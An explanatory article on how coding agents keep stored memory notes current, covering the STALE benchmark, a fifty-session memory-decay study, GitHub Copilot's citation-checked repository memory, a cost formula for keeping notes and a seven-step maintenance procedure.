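An agent can't check some of its notes against the code. For example, a developer might tell the agent that the team tests every release on a spare server, and later mention that the company has cancelled its server contract. Nobody has said that the note about testing is now wrong, so the agent has to infer it.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of inference in everyday conversations. In one example, a user talks about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg. In another, someone who lives in Seattle starts setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. The benchmark has 400 such cases, hidden in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions about each. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best ordinary model tested.

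| Type of question | Example | New information about the same fact (Portland) | New information about a related fact (broken leg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old fact | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | The user cycles every day, so plan the bike's maintenance | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new fact | Suggest a commute for this week | 71% | 55% |

Its average was 55.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored only 15.7%. Stronger models have come out since, and the benchmark contains no code. But developers often make requests that assume something that is no longer true. Someone who asks for "another test for the SQLite backend" may have forgotten that the project moved to a different database last month.

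Storing the newer information was not enough. When LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test, searched for the answer to a direct question, it found the newer information 77.5% of the time. But it ranked the older information first 88.2% of the time and the newer information first only 5.2% of the time.

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a system that deals with conflicts as soon as new information arrives. It looks for older entries on the same or related subjects, decides which are no longer valid, and bases later answers on those that remain. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 8.7% to 68.0%. Nearly all the advantage over Gemini came from questions that assume the old fact, where CUPMem got 78% and 75% right. It got only 32% and 43% right on requests that depended on the new fact without mentioning it, so marking an old note as invalid doesn't ensure that the agent will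 act on its replacement.

### Loss over fifty sessions

Notes can also fail when the facts haven't changed, because an agent accumulates more notes or keeps rewriting them. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, simulated 50 sessions with an assistant in six settings, one of which was planning changes to a Python codebase. The user gave all the basic facts in the first eight sessions, and other facts changed along the way. The table shows how often the assistant still gave the unchanged facts correctly at session 50, with the drop since session 8 in brackets. It also shows how often the assistant gave an old version of a fact that had changed.

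| Type of memory | Unchanged facts, GPT-6 Luna | Unchanged facts, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Old version given, GPT-6 Luna | Old version given, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over all past conversations | 62% (−37) | 69% (−29) | 54% | 56% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 87% (−3) | 92% (−5) | 6% | 4% |
| Notes that the model repeatedly condenses | 2% (−47) | 8% (−83) | 4% | 13% |

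Search keeps everything, including every old version of a fact, and the current version is often missing from the results. Condensing usually keeps the latest value of a changing fact but loses facts that the user mentioned once and never changed. The notes that the model managed itself preserved both current values and facts mentioned only once, but this depended on the model. When the older GPT-4o-mini took over GPT-6 Luna's notes at session 30, 18% more of the stored facts were gone by session 50 than if Luna had continued.

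Putting the whole history in the input worked best for unchanged facts, at 94% for Luna and 97% for Haiku. This was possible because the 50 sessions came to only about 122,000 tokens. The simulation gave the assistant no repository to consult. One question was about the name of a project's logging module, which a real coding agent could find with a quick search. The losses matter more for information that isn't in the code, such as why a team rejected a design.

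### Copilot's repository memory

GitHub has added a memory to Copilot, its family of coding agents. GitHub (2026) explained in January that Copilot stores each fact about a repository with citations to the lines of code that support it. In its example, an agent finds an API version number in three places and stores the rule that the three copies must match, along with their locations and the reason for the rule.

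Copilot checks stored facts against the current code. At the start of a session, it receives the most recent facts and an instruction to read the cited lines on the current branch before applying any fact. If the code contradicts a fact, or the cited lines no longer exist, the agent should store a corrected version. If the fact still holds and is useful, the agent should store it again, which renews its date. GitHub considered a separate service to clean up old facts but judged it too complex and expensive, especially since the agents would still have needed to check facts before using them.

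This check depends on a model's judgement, whereas comparing digests is mechanical. Judgement works better in the version-number example when a developer raises all three numbers from 2.1.4 to 2.2.0. Every digest changes, but anyone who reads the lines can see that the rule still holds. But a model can misjudge, as Haiku did when it dismissed a correct list. Neither method detects a version number added in a fourth place, because the three citations would still be accurate even though the stored rule would be incomplete.

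GitHub tested the system with planted facts that contradicted the code and reports that the agents consistently found and corrected them, but gives no counts. In a trial, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the memory and 83% when it didn't. The difference is too large to be chance, but it measures the value of the memory as a whole, and GitHub doesn't report a comparison with the same memory without the checks.

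GitHub (2026) also first announced that every fact Copilot stores would expire after 28 days. Its current documentation applies this limit only to unused facts, and GitHub notes that the 28 days may restart when Copilot successfully checks and uses a fact. The limit clears out clutter but is a poor way to tell whether a fact is still true, since a fact can become false in a day or stay true for years. The checks matter most for facts Copilot learned from a proposed change that the team rejected, because the code they describe may never have become part of the project.

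According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking an agent to forget a stored fact only downvotes it, and users have to go to the settings page on GitHub to delete it permanently. Administrators can also turn the memory off for a repository, but this leaves existing facts in place, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

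### When a note is worth its cost

Suppose that working something out from the code takes R tokens and checking a note about it takes V. If the note is still valid with probability q, using it costs V + (1 − q)R on average, because the agent has to start again when the check fails. The saving per use is therefore qR − V. A note that the agent loads in every session also adds its own length, L, whether or not the agent needs it. If a share u of sessions use the note, it is worth keeping when

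u(qR − V) > L.

| | How the program calculates prices | Which NumPy version the project uses |
|---|---|---|
| Working it out afresh (R) | 20,000 tokens | 300 tokens |
| Checking the note (V) | 1,000 | 300 |
| Chance that the note is valid (q) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of sessions that use it (u) | 2% | 50% |
| Length of the note (L) | 60 | 20 |
| Net effect per session | 240 tokens saved | 50 tokens lost |

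These figures are invented, but the contrast is typical. The version number is on a single line of `requirements.txt`, so checking the note takes as long as looking up the version itself. The note on prices is worthwhile even though few sessions need it, and would remain so until the chance that it was valid fell below 20%.

The formula holds only if the check catches every stale note. If the check misses one in ten, and each miss leads to 100,000 tokens of wasted work, each use of the note on prices takes an extra 2,000 tokens on average. That is still much less than the 15,000 it saves, but in a payment system a bug caused by a miss could cost far more than the tokens.

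### A procedure for maintaining notes

1. Store what is expensive to rediscover. Good candidates are the causes of past bugs, approaches that failed, reasons for decisions, and rules that connect distant files. Leave out whatever a quick search of the code can answer, and the status of unfinished tasks.

2. Record the evidence with the claim. Include the exact function, setting or table entry, the commit, and how the agent checked it, since a test that ran is stronger evidence than a glance at the code. Add a digest if the material has no commit history or the agent had uncommitted edits. For something a person said, record who said it and when.

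3. Recheck just before use. Compare the digests, or run `git diff` from the recorded commit on the files involved. If nothing that the claim depends on has changed, use it. A calendar can't replace this check, though it can help clear out notes that nobody uses.

4. If something has changed, read the change. Should the claim still hold, update its evidence. Otherwise replace the old note, because a search may return the old version first if both remain.

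5. Look for related notes when news arrives. If a developer mentions a new database, search at once for notes about tests, backups and deployment that assumed the old one. A later request may take the old database for granted.

6. Withdraw a note when nobody can check it. Tell the team what is missing and leave the working code alone. Do the same with a note that has no recorded evidence, unless the agent can confirm it from the current code.

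7. Read the code afresh when that costs little more than checking the note, when most of the relevant code has changed, or when a mistake would be expensive. For a project small enough to fit in the model's input, reading all of it may be simpler than maintaining notes, except for the reasons and failed attempts that the code doesn't contain.
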